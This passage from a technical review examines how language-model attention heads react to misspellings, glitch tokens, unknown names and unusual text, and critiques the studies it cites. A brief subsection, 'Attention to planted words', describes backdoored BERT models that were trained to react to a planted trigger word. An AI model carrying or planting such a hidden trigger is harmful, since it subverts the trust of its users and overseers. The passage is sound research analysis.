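A positive response means the head concentrates its attention more on misspelled text, and a negative one means it spreads its attention more widely. The average response was slightly negative in every model, between −0.0032 and −0.0053. The largest negative responses were about ten times the size of the largest positive ones. Tsuji and colleagues concluded that heads repair misspellings by using a wide range of nearby and distant context instead of focusing on particular tokens.

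The formula separates misspellings from ordinary splits less well when the response is negative. If a head scores 0.50 on clean text and 0.46 on both the split and the misspelled text, the formula subtracts the higher control and gives a response of −0.04, even though the head scores the same on the misspelled text as on the correctly spelled split text. This would happen less often if the researchers added the scores of all positions, as their published formula does, because the longer split text would then usually be the higher control. Taking the higher of two controls also lowers every head's response, which may partly explain why the averages were negative.

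A head may spread its attention more widely because a misspelling has made the one word it normally attends to harder to find, not because it is repairing the misspelling. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish heads that help from heads that the misspelling disrupts. They give an example of each from Gemma 2 9B, using a definition in which "processed" was misspelled as "pbrocessed". They describe one early-layer head as repairing the misspelling by connecting synonyms. Another head normally recognizes sentence boundaries, and they judged that the misspelling had disrupted it.

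### What happened when they removed the heads

Tsuji and colleagues switched off the 1.5% of heads with the strongest responses, positive or negative, and compared this with switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. In Gemma 2, that was 3, 10 or 22 heads, depending on model size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. With no heads switched off, accuracy on clean text was 100% by design.

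| Model | Misspelled, all heads | Clean, random heads removed | Misspelled, random heads removed | Clean, typo heads removed | Misspelled, typo heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86 | 87 | 80 | 81 | 75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93 | 80 | 76 | 89 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95 | 35 | 33 | 69 | 67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90 | 10 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
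| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92 | 97 | 88 | 46 | 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 55 | 53 | 39 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 95 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

On misspelled text, removing typo heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads in five models and less in the other five. The clearest evidence that typo heads matter comes from Qwen 2.5 3B, where removing them cut accuracy to 41%, compared with 88% for random heads. In Gemma 2 27B, removing random heads lowered accuracy far more. In all three Llama models and the two largest Qwen models, accuracy fell below 20% whichever heads were removed, which was too low to show much difference.

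The random baseline is also unreliable. The researchers ran each experiment once, and a random selection may include a head essential to almost everything the model does. This could explain why removing random heads hardly affected Qwen 2.5 3B but nearly disabled several other models. Repeating the test with many random selections would show how unusual the damage from removing typo heads is.

In nine of the ten models, removing typo heads lowered accuracy by more percentage points on clean text than on misspelled text. In the tenth, Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell by 11 points on clean text and 12 on misspelled text. If these heads worked mainly on misspellings, accuracy should have fallen much less on clean text.

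Tsuji and colleagues similarly suggested that typo heads also help the models process general grammar, word structure and context. The loss of accuracy on clean text shows that the heads do more than handle typos, but the experiment does not identify what else they do, because its only task was naming words from definitions.

The evidence for typo neurons is stronger. The researchers selected the 0.5% of feed-forward neurons whose activity rose most on misspelled text relative to both controls. These neurons were more active on misspelled text than on split text, so splitting alone is less likely to explain their response. In all ten models, removing them lowered accuracy on misspelled text more than removing random neurons did. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, accuracy fell from 86% to 73%, while removing random neurons left it at 87%. Accuracy on clean text also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these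 neurons, too, help process correctly spelled text.

Tsuji and colleagues found typo neurons in the middle layers of every model they tested and took this as evidence that models use wider context to repair misspellings. Wei and colleagues found that context hardly mattered. The difference between their tasks may explain the disagreement. Wei and colleagues used long words with the first and last letters in place, which leaves many clues to each word's identity. Tsuji and colleagues asked models to name a word from its definition, which requires combining information from the whole definition even when every word is spelled correctly.

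### Do these heads respond to unfamiliar words?

The evidence suggests that merging heads in decoders, like the one in the translation model, respond to a word being split, not to its rarity. The two are easy to confuse because rare words are split more often. If 90% of rare words and 5% of common words in a text were split, a head that acts only on later pieces would act on rare words 18 times as often as on common ones, without using any information about frequency.

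A better test would compare common and rare words that normally split into the same number of pieces. If a head's effect were stronger on the rare words, the head might respond to unfamiliarity as well as to structure. Neither Ferrando and Voita nor Busigin and Pinter made this comparison. The results do not show whether typo heads respond to unfamiliar spelling, extra tokens or the loss of a word they need.

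A head in a later layer could still detect that the model has failed to recognize a word. Busigin and Pinter compared the 20% of split words that the model reconstructed best with the 20% that it reconstructed worst. In Llama 2-7B, a linear measurement of the vector at the last piece distinguished the two groups after only three layers, with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. They did not test whether any later head uses this information.

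## Tokens that training hardly used

The model hardly ever processed some tokens in training, unlike the common tokens that can make up a rare word. A head may behave unusually on such a token because training never determined how the head should treat it, rather than because the head learned to respond to rarity. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) excluded the rarest tokens from its search for dedicated heads, so the evidence here comes mainly from research on glitch tokens.

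### How a vocabulary entry goes unused

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) points out that a string becomes a token only if it is frequent enough in the tokenizer's own training text. That text can be unrepresentative. Land and Bartolo traced several under-trained tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to single documents. For example, "Ostschwizertütsch" entered the vocabulary because of a source file that contained solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect.

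GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 use nearly the same tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the dataset used to build the tokenizer. In each model, Land and Bartolo tested tokens they suspected were under-trained, and confirmed about 1% of them in GPT-NeoX and about 18% in OLMo.

Vocabulary entries can also go unused because of how developers prepare the training text. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that a large group of the 131,072 vocabulary entries never occurred in the training data checked for a model with 120 billion parameters. Some were code tokens, so the developers added source code with tab indentation and Windows line endings, where those tokens were common.

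Other entries are hardly used because, like "safeguar", they are leftover fragments of longer tokens. *MinGram* (2026) counts how often the tokens of several tokenizers occur in one training corpus. With byte pair encoding, "impse" occurred 6 times, "Entreprene" 16 times and "lawsu" 17 times. The full words, "glimpse", "entrepreneur" and "lawsuit", are not especially rare.

Untrained tokens can still appear in normal use, especially when the training set is small. *Morphology Aware Reversible Semantic Tokenization and Hierarchical Word Composition* (2026) compares tokenizers for small Tamil language models. Depending on the tokenizer, 2% to 15% of the test items contained a token absent from training.

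### What training leaves in the vectors

Besides each token's input embedding, a model has an output embedding, which it uses to score the token as a possible next token. In many models these are separate. A training step then changes a token's input embedding only if the token is in the text, apart from weight decay, which multiplies parameters by a number slightly below 1. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the input embedding of an unused token after t steps is:

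e(t) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ · e(0)

If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, the vector shrinks to about 5% of its initial length after 100,000 steps but keeps its initial random direction. Some models don't apply weight decay to unused embeddings, and Land and Bartolo found that these vectors stay at a low but non-zero length.

A head multiplies this leftover vector by query, key and value matrices trained on other tokens. Training never corrected the results, so a high attention score would be an accident. Layer normalization usually scales even a short vector to a standard length, so the head receives a full-sized input with a random direction. However, the normalization adds a small constant to avoid division by zero, which can keep an extremely short vector short.

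In the first layer of a model with rotary position encoding and no biases, an unused token whose key is close to zero scores about 0 with every query. If all the other keys score −3, the unused token receives about 20 times as much attention as each of them. If they score 3, it receives about a twentieth as much. If its query is close to zero, the token spreads its attention evenly, and if its value is close to zero, other positions copy almost nothing from it. A head can therefore seem to respond specifically to unused tokens, with high or low attention, even if it receives no information about token frequency.

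Output embeddings change at every step, whether or not the token appears. If h is the model's final vector at some position and p is the probability it gives to an unused token, one step of plain gradient descent changes that token's output embedding by:

change = −η · p · h

All unused tokens therefore move in a similar direction, away from the model's typical final vector. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for input and output ("tied embeddings"), so their unused tokens also end up with similar input vectors. A head may then give these tokens similar keys and respond to them as a group. This would closely resemble a learned response to rarity, even though training never shaped how the head responds to these tokens as keys.

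### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo used these effects to find candidate under-trained tokens. If a model has separate input and output embedding matrices, they looked for short input embeddings. If it has tied embeddings, they averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused and looked for other vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the average.

They checked both indicators on OLMo, for which they had counts of every token in the training text. The indicators correlated strongly with token frequency across the whole vocabulary, not only among the rarest tokens. They tested 49,575 tokens with prompts and confirmed 191 as under-trained, 175 of which they had already found by testing only the 2% with the most suspicious embeddings.

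The indicator for tied embeddings requires some tokens that are known to be unused. *MUTANT* (2025) describes models with dummy tokens added to the vocabulary for this purpose. Vocabularies that developers extend after training are harder to check. In *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025), new tokens start with vectors derived from existing ones, so the vector of a barely trained token may look normal. The researchers therefore also measured how far each vector moved during further training.

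In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) analyzed the output matrix of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B without running the model and recovered one well-known Chinese glitch token. One known case is not enough to estimate how many such tokens the method misses.

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searches for the tokens that make a model most uncertain about its next token when it has to repeat them. The method makes no assumptions about what an abnormal embedding looks like. Across ten models, an average of 612 of its first 1,000 candidates were glitch tokens, 10.5% more than with the best earlier method tested.

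### Most glitch tokens are probably not under-trained

Many studies call a token a glitch token if the model fails a simple test on it, whatever the cause, and the number of glitch tokens depends heavily on the test. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B to repeat every token in its vocabulary. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had ten models repeat each token, spell it and count its characters.

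| Study | Criterion | Tokens that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Suspicious embedding, and a probability below 1% on repetitive prompts | 20 of 639 candidates in Llama 2 7B |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fails to repeat the token | 6,425 of 32,000 (20%) in Llama 2 7B |
| Li and colleagues | Fails to repeat, spell or measure it | 7,895 of 182,517 (4%) across three tokenizers |
| Tang and colleagues | Fails to repeat, spell or measure it | 12% to 20% of the vocabulary in each of ten models |

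Li's team found a smaller share than Zhang's team did, even though Li's criterion seems broader. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because Li's team included worked examples and the beginning of a correct answer, whereas Zhang's team only asked the model to repeat the token.

A model can also fail these tests because it is bad at the task. In Tang and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B had 22,026 glitch tokens and Llama 3.1 70B had 15,878, although both use the same vocabulary. In each model, 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the character-count test.

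Replacing the token often helps, though. Tang and colleagues searched for other tokens that spell the same string and fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average. For example, a model described "fortawesome" as a fort-building game when it was a single token, but recognized it as an icon library after the replacement. Undoing the tokenizer's last merge fixed only 38% to 44% of glitch tokens in the three models where they tried it.

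### Attention to glitch tokens in Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues compared how Llama 2 processes glitch tokens and normal ones. They used 6,425 prompts with a glitch token and 6,425 with a normal token, chosen at random from those the model could repeat. They recorded each layer's attention weights and feed-forward activations during the first pass through the model.

In some heads, the attention weights for normal tokens clustered at low values, while those for glitch tokens were more scattered. In examples from two other models, the weights were higher for glitch tokens. In Qwen-7B, they were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral-7B, they were around 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

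These figures do not show that the heads attended more to the glitch tokens. The paper defines an attention pattern as one row of the weight matrix, apparently the row for the last position in the prompt. The distributions combine that position's weights on all the tokens before it, so a high weight could be on the glitch token or elsewhere in the prompt.

The researchers also compared the layers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to turn it into the other. The largest differences were in layers 19 to 31, near the end of the network. They concluded that glitch tokens cause small disturbances early on, which later layers amplify.

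The choice of tokens suggests another explanation for the difference in attention. Llama 2 repeated every normal token correctly and every glitch token incorrectly, so the groups also differ in the answer the model is about to give. Late layers help produce that answer, and their attention could differ for this reason alone. A head that responded directly to an untrained embedding could do so as early as the first layer.

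### From attention patterns to a detector

Zhang and colleagues used these differences to build a detector. They tested a random 10% of the vocabulary with the repetition prompt and labeled each token as normal or glitch. They collected the attention patterns and two kinds of feed-forward activation from selected layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2), then compressed them to 75 numbers per token. With these numbers and labels, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a boundary, and used it to classify the rest of the vocabulary. Finally, they ran the repetition test on every token it flagged and kept only those that failed.

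On five models, every token the detector reported was a glitch token (100% precision). The final test guarantees this because it also defines what counts as a glitch token. The detector found 69% of all glitch tokens in Llama 2 and 64% on average (recall). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.78 in the main comparison and 0.86 in a separate experiment.

Without the final test, the F1 score fell to between 0.42 and 0.61, depending on the model, which is a better measure of how informative the internal features are. Flagging every token would score between 0.16 and 0.34, so the features contain useful information. But they include feed-forward activations as well as attention, so these scores do not measure how informative the heads are on their own.

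### What the comparison leaves out

The normal tokens were a random sample, and the researchers did not match them to the glitch tokens by frequency, language or type. The normal tokens probably include a larger share of common English words, while the glitch tokens may include more foreign fragments, symbols and single bytes. A head that distinguished English from other languages could produce the same result. Llama 2 has 1,024 heads, and some would probably behave differently on almost any two such groups.

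The glitch tokens are also a poor sample of under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in Llama 2 7B, which would be about 0.3% of the 6,425 glitch tokens. Their criterion was strict and they left out some types of token, but even ten times as many would be about 3%.

Researchers could separate the effect of rarity from that of lack of training by comparing common tokens, rare tokens that the model has learned well, and under-trained tokens, all matched for language, length and type. A head that tracks rarity should respond to both the well-learned rare tokens and the under-trained ones, while a head that reacts to untrained vectors should respond only to the under-trained ones. Tang and colleagues' replacements are another useful control because they change the tokens but not the string. Neither test would cover unknown names made of ordinary tokens.

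It is also unclear whether the same kinds of head respond in different models. Zhang and colleagues found differences in all three models they examined, but did not identify individual heads. Heads with the same number in separately trained models need not do the same thing, so a comparison would have to match heads by what they do, such as attending to the previous token.

The researchers also did not test whether any head causes the failures. They repaired an average of 50% of glitch tokens by adjusting feed-forward activations, but left attention unchanged to avoid disrupting the relationships between tokens. Tang and colleagues applied the same repair to ten models with their three tests and fixed 25%, but this did not test the role of the heads either.

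### Attention to planted words

Heads can also focus on a word because training made it important. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) examines BERT models trained to react to a planted word. When the word appeared, some heads shifted their attention to it from the tokens they normally attend to, and a pruning test suggested that this shift was the main cause of the models' abnormal behavior. Planted words can be rare, but the paper's example, "entirely", is common, so these heads respond to the word because of what the model learned in training, not because the word is rare.

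## Names the model does not know

A name can be unfamiliar to a model even when all its tokens are well trained. "Wilson Brown" consists of two common words, but the basketball player is made up, so the model has no birth date to recall for him. Unlike an under-trained token, the name has normal initial vectors, and a head can respond to the missing knowledge only after the earlier layers that would recognize a known name.

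Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, suggest that some heads in decoder models attend less to names the model has learned little about. That would be the opposite of what the rare-words head does in translation models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 search more broadly for heads whose attention changes when the model's answer is wrong.

### How a later position fetches a fact

Given the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays", a model should continue with "basketball". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) and related studies suggest that it does so in roughly three steps:

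1. Early heads gather the parts of the name at its last token, "James", much as merging heads join the pieces of a word.
2. Feed-forward networks add facts about the person to the vector at that position, including his sport.
3. In later layers, heads at the last position of the prompt attend to the name and copy the relevant fact from it.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar process in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The process may differ in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feed-forward networks play a key role in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

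If the name is "Wilson Brown", the second step has no facts to add. The later heads could still attend to the name with normal weights and copy a vector with nothing useful in it. Alternatively, the missing facts could change the name's key and lower its score. Suppose a head normally gives a name 50% of its attention. If the name's score falls by 2 and the other scores stay the same, its share drops to about 12%. The rest goes to other tokens, such as an attention sink.

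### Attention to names and correct answers

In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) studied this attention in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compiled over 40,000 questions, including the birth years of 13,631 basketball players, and measured how strongly the last position of the prompt drew on the name. If a name had several tokens, they used the highest value, because the name's last token doesn't always receive the most attention. In "Kelly Oubre Jr.", for example, most of the attention went to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr.".

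The models answered more accurately when the name contributed more to the last position. However, the measure of contribution was the one Kobayashi and colleagues used, so a larger value could come from more attention to the name or from a longer copied vector.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then tested whether attention weights alone can predict a player's popularity, measured by the number of links on the player's page in Wikidata, a public database. Michael Jordan has more than 90 links, while Gur Shelef has at most 10. A linear regression on the weights of all heads predicted the popularity of players not used to fit it, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in each model. The test left out players with fewer than 15 links, so it does not cover the most obscure names. The result also doesn't show that heads generally attend more to popular players, because a regression can give any head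 a negative coefficient.

The researchers used the same weights to predict whether an answer would be correct. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

| Question | Correct answers | Attention to the name | Popularity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of a basketball player | 66% | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Founding year of a football team | 38% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
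| Director of a film | 86% | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Performer of a song | 44% | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Attention also predicted correctness better than popularity did in the two smaller models, though confidence was better still on all four kinds of question. On questions about people's native languages, attention did better than confidence. In the largest model, attention had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.82 for confidence.

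Attention predicted the answers better than popularity did, which suggests that attention reflects more than how well known a name is. But the comparison is uneven, because the attention predictor for the largest model had 5,120 inputs, one for each head, and the popularity predictor had only one. The number of links is also a rough substitute for how often a name occurs in the training text, and an exact count might have predicted the answers better.

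### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for the information that could cause such a change in attention. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

They then analyzed the vector at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks a vector down into a sum of learned directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other:

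score = share of known names with the feature active − share of unknown names with it active

A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked features by their lowest score on any of the four kinds of name and chose those that ranked highest. The best features were in the middle layers. In the two smaller Llama 2 models, attention from the first half of the layers was usually enough to predict errors, which fits with models recognizing names by about that depth.

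The unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men", while the known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "Yellow Submarine" and "12 Angry Men". "20 Angry Men" contains only ordinary words, so rare tokens cannot explain the difference. An unfamiliar phrase might explain it, since the model has probably seen "12 Angry Men" many times and "20 Angry Men" hardly ever. So the examples don't show whether the feature responds to missing facts or to unfamiliar phrases.

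### What steering does to the heads

To test what the features do, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction d to the model's vector x, a method known as steering:

x_new = x + αd

The number α sets how strongly a feature is added. In the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, adding the feature for unknown names made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the feature for known names had a weaker effect on refusals overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

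The researchers then examined the heads that copy facts from names. In the smaller model, two of the most important were head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20. Both attended more from the last position to a known name than to an unknown one. Adding the feature for unknown names at the last token of a known name reduced attention to the name, and adding the feature for known names increased it. The researchers compared these effects with those of a random direction and concluded that the features regulate attention to names, probably through the keys.

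This is stronger evidence than the Llama 2 correlations because the researchers changed the features and then observed the heads. They also found changes in the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Gemma model, although the feature for unknown names had a subtler effect in the latter. But steering can exaggerate a feature's normal role. In the refusal tests, the added vector was about twice as long as the model's own vector. If the attention tests used a similar strength, they show that the features can control attention, but not how much of the natural difference between known and unknown names the features explain.

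### Unpopular or unknown?

The heads in Gemma seem to do the reverse of the rare-words head, but the two findings don't conflict. The rare-words head is in the first layer of a translation encoder, where the model has not yet combined the parts of a name. The Gemma heads act after the model has had many layers to recognize the name. A single model could therefore give a rare surname extra attention in an early layer and less attention in a later one.

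It is also hard to tell whether the later heads respond to missing knowledge or to low popularity. A model usually sees popular names more often and learns more facts about them. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by what the model knew but did not match the known and unknown names by popularity, so the known names are probably more popular on average.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared pairs of Llama 2 models on the same players, which holds each player's popularity constant. Where the player's name contributed relatively more in the larger model than in the smaller one, often only the larger model answered correctly. This suggests that the name's contribution depends on what each model has learned as well as on how famous the player is. The control is only partial, because the models also differ in size and in their attention heads.

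Training models on chosen facts would allow a cleaner test. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) compares models trained on new facts with a model trained only on facts it already knew. In biographical questions, attention to the person's name was highest in layers 12 to 24 of 28. The paper proposes adding some known facts late in training to restore the model's attention patterns and reduce false answers. Researchers could adapt this design by mentioning two groups of invented people equally often but giving facts about only one group. If the heads still attended less to the group without facts, low frequency could not explain the difference.

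### Heads that change when an answer is wrong

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, studied attention within the model's answer rather than to a name in the question. They asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model mentioned a falcon. One head in layer 29 usually attended strongly from each word of the answer to the token before it, but this attention dropped sharply at "falcon".

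The researchers found similar drops in other models. They called the heads "uncertainty-aware" and automatically selected the head in each layer with the highest average attention to the previous token. These heads are therefore close to ordinary previous-token heads, but they behave differently when the query is the wrong token. "Falcon" may also be rarer or more surprising than the correct words, and a head that responded to either property could show the same drop. Comparing correct and incorrect tokens with similar frequency and surprisal would help separate these explanations.

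Attention alone was a weak signal. The full method combines it with the probability of each token and carries uncertainty forward from earlier tokens. Vazhentsev and colleagues scored each method on how well it picked out poor answers to reject, with higher scores being better. Across 12 datasets, the full method averaged 0.413 with Llama 3.1 8B, while an earlier attention-only method scored 0.144 even after they adapted it to use the selected heads. But removing attention from the full method often made the results substantially worse.

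van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each head's attention was from an even spread:

divergence = log T − H

Here T is the number of tokens the head can attend to and H is the entropy of its attention weights, which is highest when attention is even. Like the score that Tsuji and colleagues used for misspellings, the divergence is 0 for perfectly even attention, but its maximum is log T instead of 1. Van Dijk averaged each head's divergence over the tokens of each answer and trained a classifier to predict from all the heads' averages whether the answer was correct. On general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, the AUROC was about 0.84 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.85 for Qwen3 4B. The paper gives identical TriviaQA results for Mistral 7B and Llama, including the error margins, so one of those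 rows may be a copying error.

The signal was spread over many heads. When van Dijk left the 50 most influential heads out of the Llama classifier, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, which shows that other heads contain similar information. The 50 heads were still active in the model, so this result does not show that the model can do without them.

No head was selected in all three models. But van Dijk matched heads by layer and number, so the models could still have heads with similar functions in different places.

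Wrong answers more often came with extremely concentrated attention. This is compatible with the idea that heads attend less to unfamiliar names, if the attention moves to a sink instead. Suppose a head with 100 available tokens splits its attention equally between a known name and the first token, giving a divergence of 3.9. If an unknown name receives 5% and the first token 95%, the divergence rises to 4.4. Answer length may also contribute, because log T grows with the number of tokens and longer answers in the TriviaQA test were more often wrong.

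Van Dijk also reports that the signal is strongest on names and numbers. Names made up 73% of the top 1% of words by divergence, but they also made up 67% of all 1,445 words analyzed. The top 1% is about 15 words, so it contained roughly 11 names, where chance would give 10. The names were in the model's answers, so the analysis measured attention from names rather than attention to them.

Even a reliable signal of missing knowledge would not catch every false answer. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish answers given without stored knowledge from answers based on false associations learned in training. They found that false associations produce internal activity similar to genuine recall. In the study by Vazhentsev and colleagues, most errors that the method rated as certain were common misconceptions. A head that attends less to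 unknown names might therefore attend normally to the name of a famous person about whom the model has learned something false.

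## Heads that change behaviour when the whole input is unusual

A head can behave differently on two kinds of text, such as source code and encyclopedia articles, even if neither contains an unfamiliar token or name. A head with nothing useful to attend to usually gives most of its attention to a sink, which adds little to its output. A large change in attention between two kinds of text may therefore mean only that the head is useful for one and not the other.

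### A head that is active on code

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head active when it adds substantially to the model's vectors and dormant when it adds very little. Their clearest example is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, counting from 0. This head gave most of its attention to the sink on Wikipedia text but attended to other tokens on GitHub code.

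Guo and colleagues first compared attention maps for three random samples of each kind of text. They then set the head's value vectors to zero, which made the model's predictions much worse on code but hardly changed them on Wikipedia text. The second test is stronger evidence because it shows that the model uses the head's output on code. They report that many heads switch between the two states, but they chose this one because its condition was easy to interpret, so it may switch more cleanly than most.

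Neither the code nor the Wikipedia text was likely to be unusual for the model, since both came from RedPajama, an open reproduction of the original Llama training data. The head seems to respond to some property of code, such as indentation or brackets, but the experiment doesn't identify which.

Heads can also be partly dormant. An and colleagues found that the attention on extreme tokens in Llama 2 7B varied between 20% and 95% across heads and tokens. If a sink's value vector is close to zero, a head that puts 95% of its attention there has only 5% left for tokens that affect its output. An and colleagues therefore describe sinks as a way for the model to scale a head's output up or down depending on context.

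### How training can make a head dormant

To study how dormant heads arise, Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head on sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one was drawn using fixed probabilities that depended only on the current character. After "t", "e" or a space, the next character was a copy of the one before that "t", "e" or space, so "ht" was followed by "h".

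The trained head attended to the previous character at these three triggers and to the start-of-text token everywhere else. Switching off the head ruined the copying but left the other predictions unchanged, because the feed-forward network handled those.

The triggers were the three most common characters in the vocabulary of 64. An analysis by frequency would therefore show the head as active on common query tokens and dormant on rarer ones, although the real cause is the copying rule.

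Guo and colleagues explain the sink through two changes that reinforce each other. If the model already predicts the next token well without the head, and copying information from ordinary tokens would make the prediction worse, training raises the sink's score, which draws attention away from those tokens. As the sink gains attention, its value vector has more effect, so training shrinks that vector until it barely changes the prediction. This makes the sink an even better place to put unused attention.

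In a simplified version of the model, with the sink's value held small and constant, its score α grows with training time t:

α(t) = ½ log t + a bounded term

If M other tokens all score 0, the sink's attention weight is:

weight = e^α / (e^α + M)

If we ignore the bounded term, a sink competing with 100 other tokens would receive 50% of the attention at t = 10,000 and 91% at t = 1,000,000. However, the full equations also have stable solutions with little attention on the sink, so they do not completely explain why trained models develop large sinks.

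The researchers looked for the same process in saved versions of OLMo 7B from different stages of training, using one short prompt about summer and winter weather. In layer 24, the average share of attention on the first token and the period rose quickly to more than 90%, while the value vectors of these tokens shrank. This fits the explanation, although the paper lists the predicted growth rate of the score as inconclusive for large models.

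They also added 128 random tokens to the end of the prompt, one at a time, and recorded each one's scores for the earlier tokens. The sinks' scores varied much less than those of the other tokens. In this layer, the sinks' scores seem to depend little on which token is attending, and a head's activity may depend mainly on whether another token scores higher. One prompt is not enough to establish this for unusual text in general.

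### Measuring the response to a shift in the data

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how a head responds to a small change in the mix of training data, whereas comparing two samples of text shows where a head is active. They studied a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward networks.

Suppose that another kind of text, such as code, replaces a small share h of the training mix. The head's susceptibility to this change is:

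χ = (1 / nβ) · ∂⟨φ⟩/∂h, at h = 0

Here φ is how much the loss on the training mix rises when the head's parameters move away from their trained values and the model's other parameters stay fixed. The angle brackets denote an average over many slightly altered versions of the model, weighted toward those with low loss. The constant nβ sets the strength of this weighting.

The definition can be rewritten as a covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together:

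χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

L is the loss on the training mix and L′ is the loss on the other text. Researchers can therefore estimate susceptibility by making many small changes to the parameters and recording both losses, without retraining the model on a new mix.

For example, suppose three altered versions of a head raise the training loss by 1, 2 and 3 units, and the gap between the loss on code and the training loss is 0, 2 and 4 units respectively. The covariance is 4/3, so the susceptibility is about −1.3. The negative sign means damage to the head harms predictions on code more than predictions in general. A positive value would mean the gap narrows as the damage increases, which suggests the head works against the patterns found in code.

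Baker and colleagues also calculated susceptibility for individual predicted tokens. They used about 163,000 tokens of GitHub code to find out why two first-layer heads differed.

| | Head 0 | Head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the positive values | 171,561 | 139,458 |
| Sum of the negative values | −145,342 | −205,255 |
| Overall sum | 26,219 | −65,797 |
| Average value when the next token is a space | −1.49 | −1.89 |

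In both heads, the space token contributed roughly ten times as much to the negative total as the next largest contributor. Spaces are especially common in code, which uses them for indentation. The space token appeared about 43,000 times in the code, 32,000 times in legal texts and 16,000 times in posts from the forum Hacker News.

Spaces account for only part of the difference between the heads. Head 1's average response to a space was 0.40 stronger, which adds up to about 17,000 over 43,000 spaces. That is 29% of the gap between the negative totals and 19% of the gap between the overall sums.

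The result also has little to do with rarity, because the target in this measurement is the space, a very common token. Earlier research on the same model identified head 1 as a previous-token head, so even a simple positional head can stand out on code.

Head 0's values depended on context as well as the token. In scientific papers, they were positive for "to" as an ordinary English word and negative for "to" inside a command in LaTeX, a typesetting language. An average over all occurrences of "to" would hide this difference.

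Susceptibility does not measure how unfamiliar a text is. The model was trained on data from the Pile, which includes GitHub code, so the experiment changed the proportions of probably familiar material. Baker and colleagues also warn against comparing the size of susceptibilities across different kinds of text, because the scale depends on how far each kind differs from the training mix. In the heads and datasets they compared, susceptibility had almost no correlation with the change in loss after ablation, so a high value is not evidence that removing the head would do much damage.

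### Induction heads on random tokens

An induction head attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so it can work even on meaningless text unlike anything in ordinary training data. Suppose a text consists of 50 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, followed by an exact copy. Even the best possible predictions would have an average surprisal of about 10.8 nats per token in the first half. A model that uses the repetition to give each correct token a probability of 90% would reduce this to about 0.1 nats in the second half.

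If the second half were new random tokens instead of a copy, the head would have almost nothing to match and would probably be inactive. Both versions are equally far from normal text, so the difference in the head's activity would come from the repetition. The head would also respond to a repeated name in an ordinary news article. Its activity on strange text is therefore not evidence that it detects unusual input.

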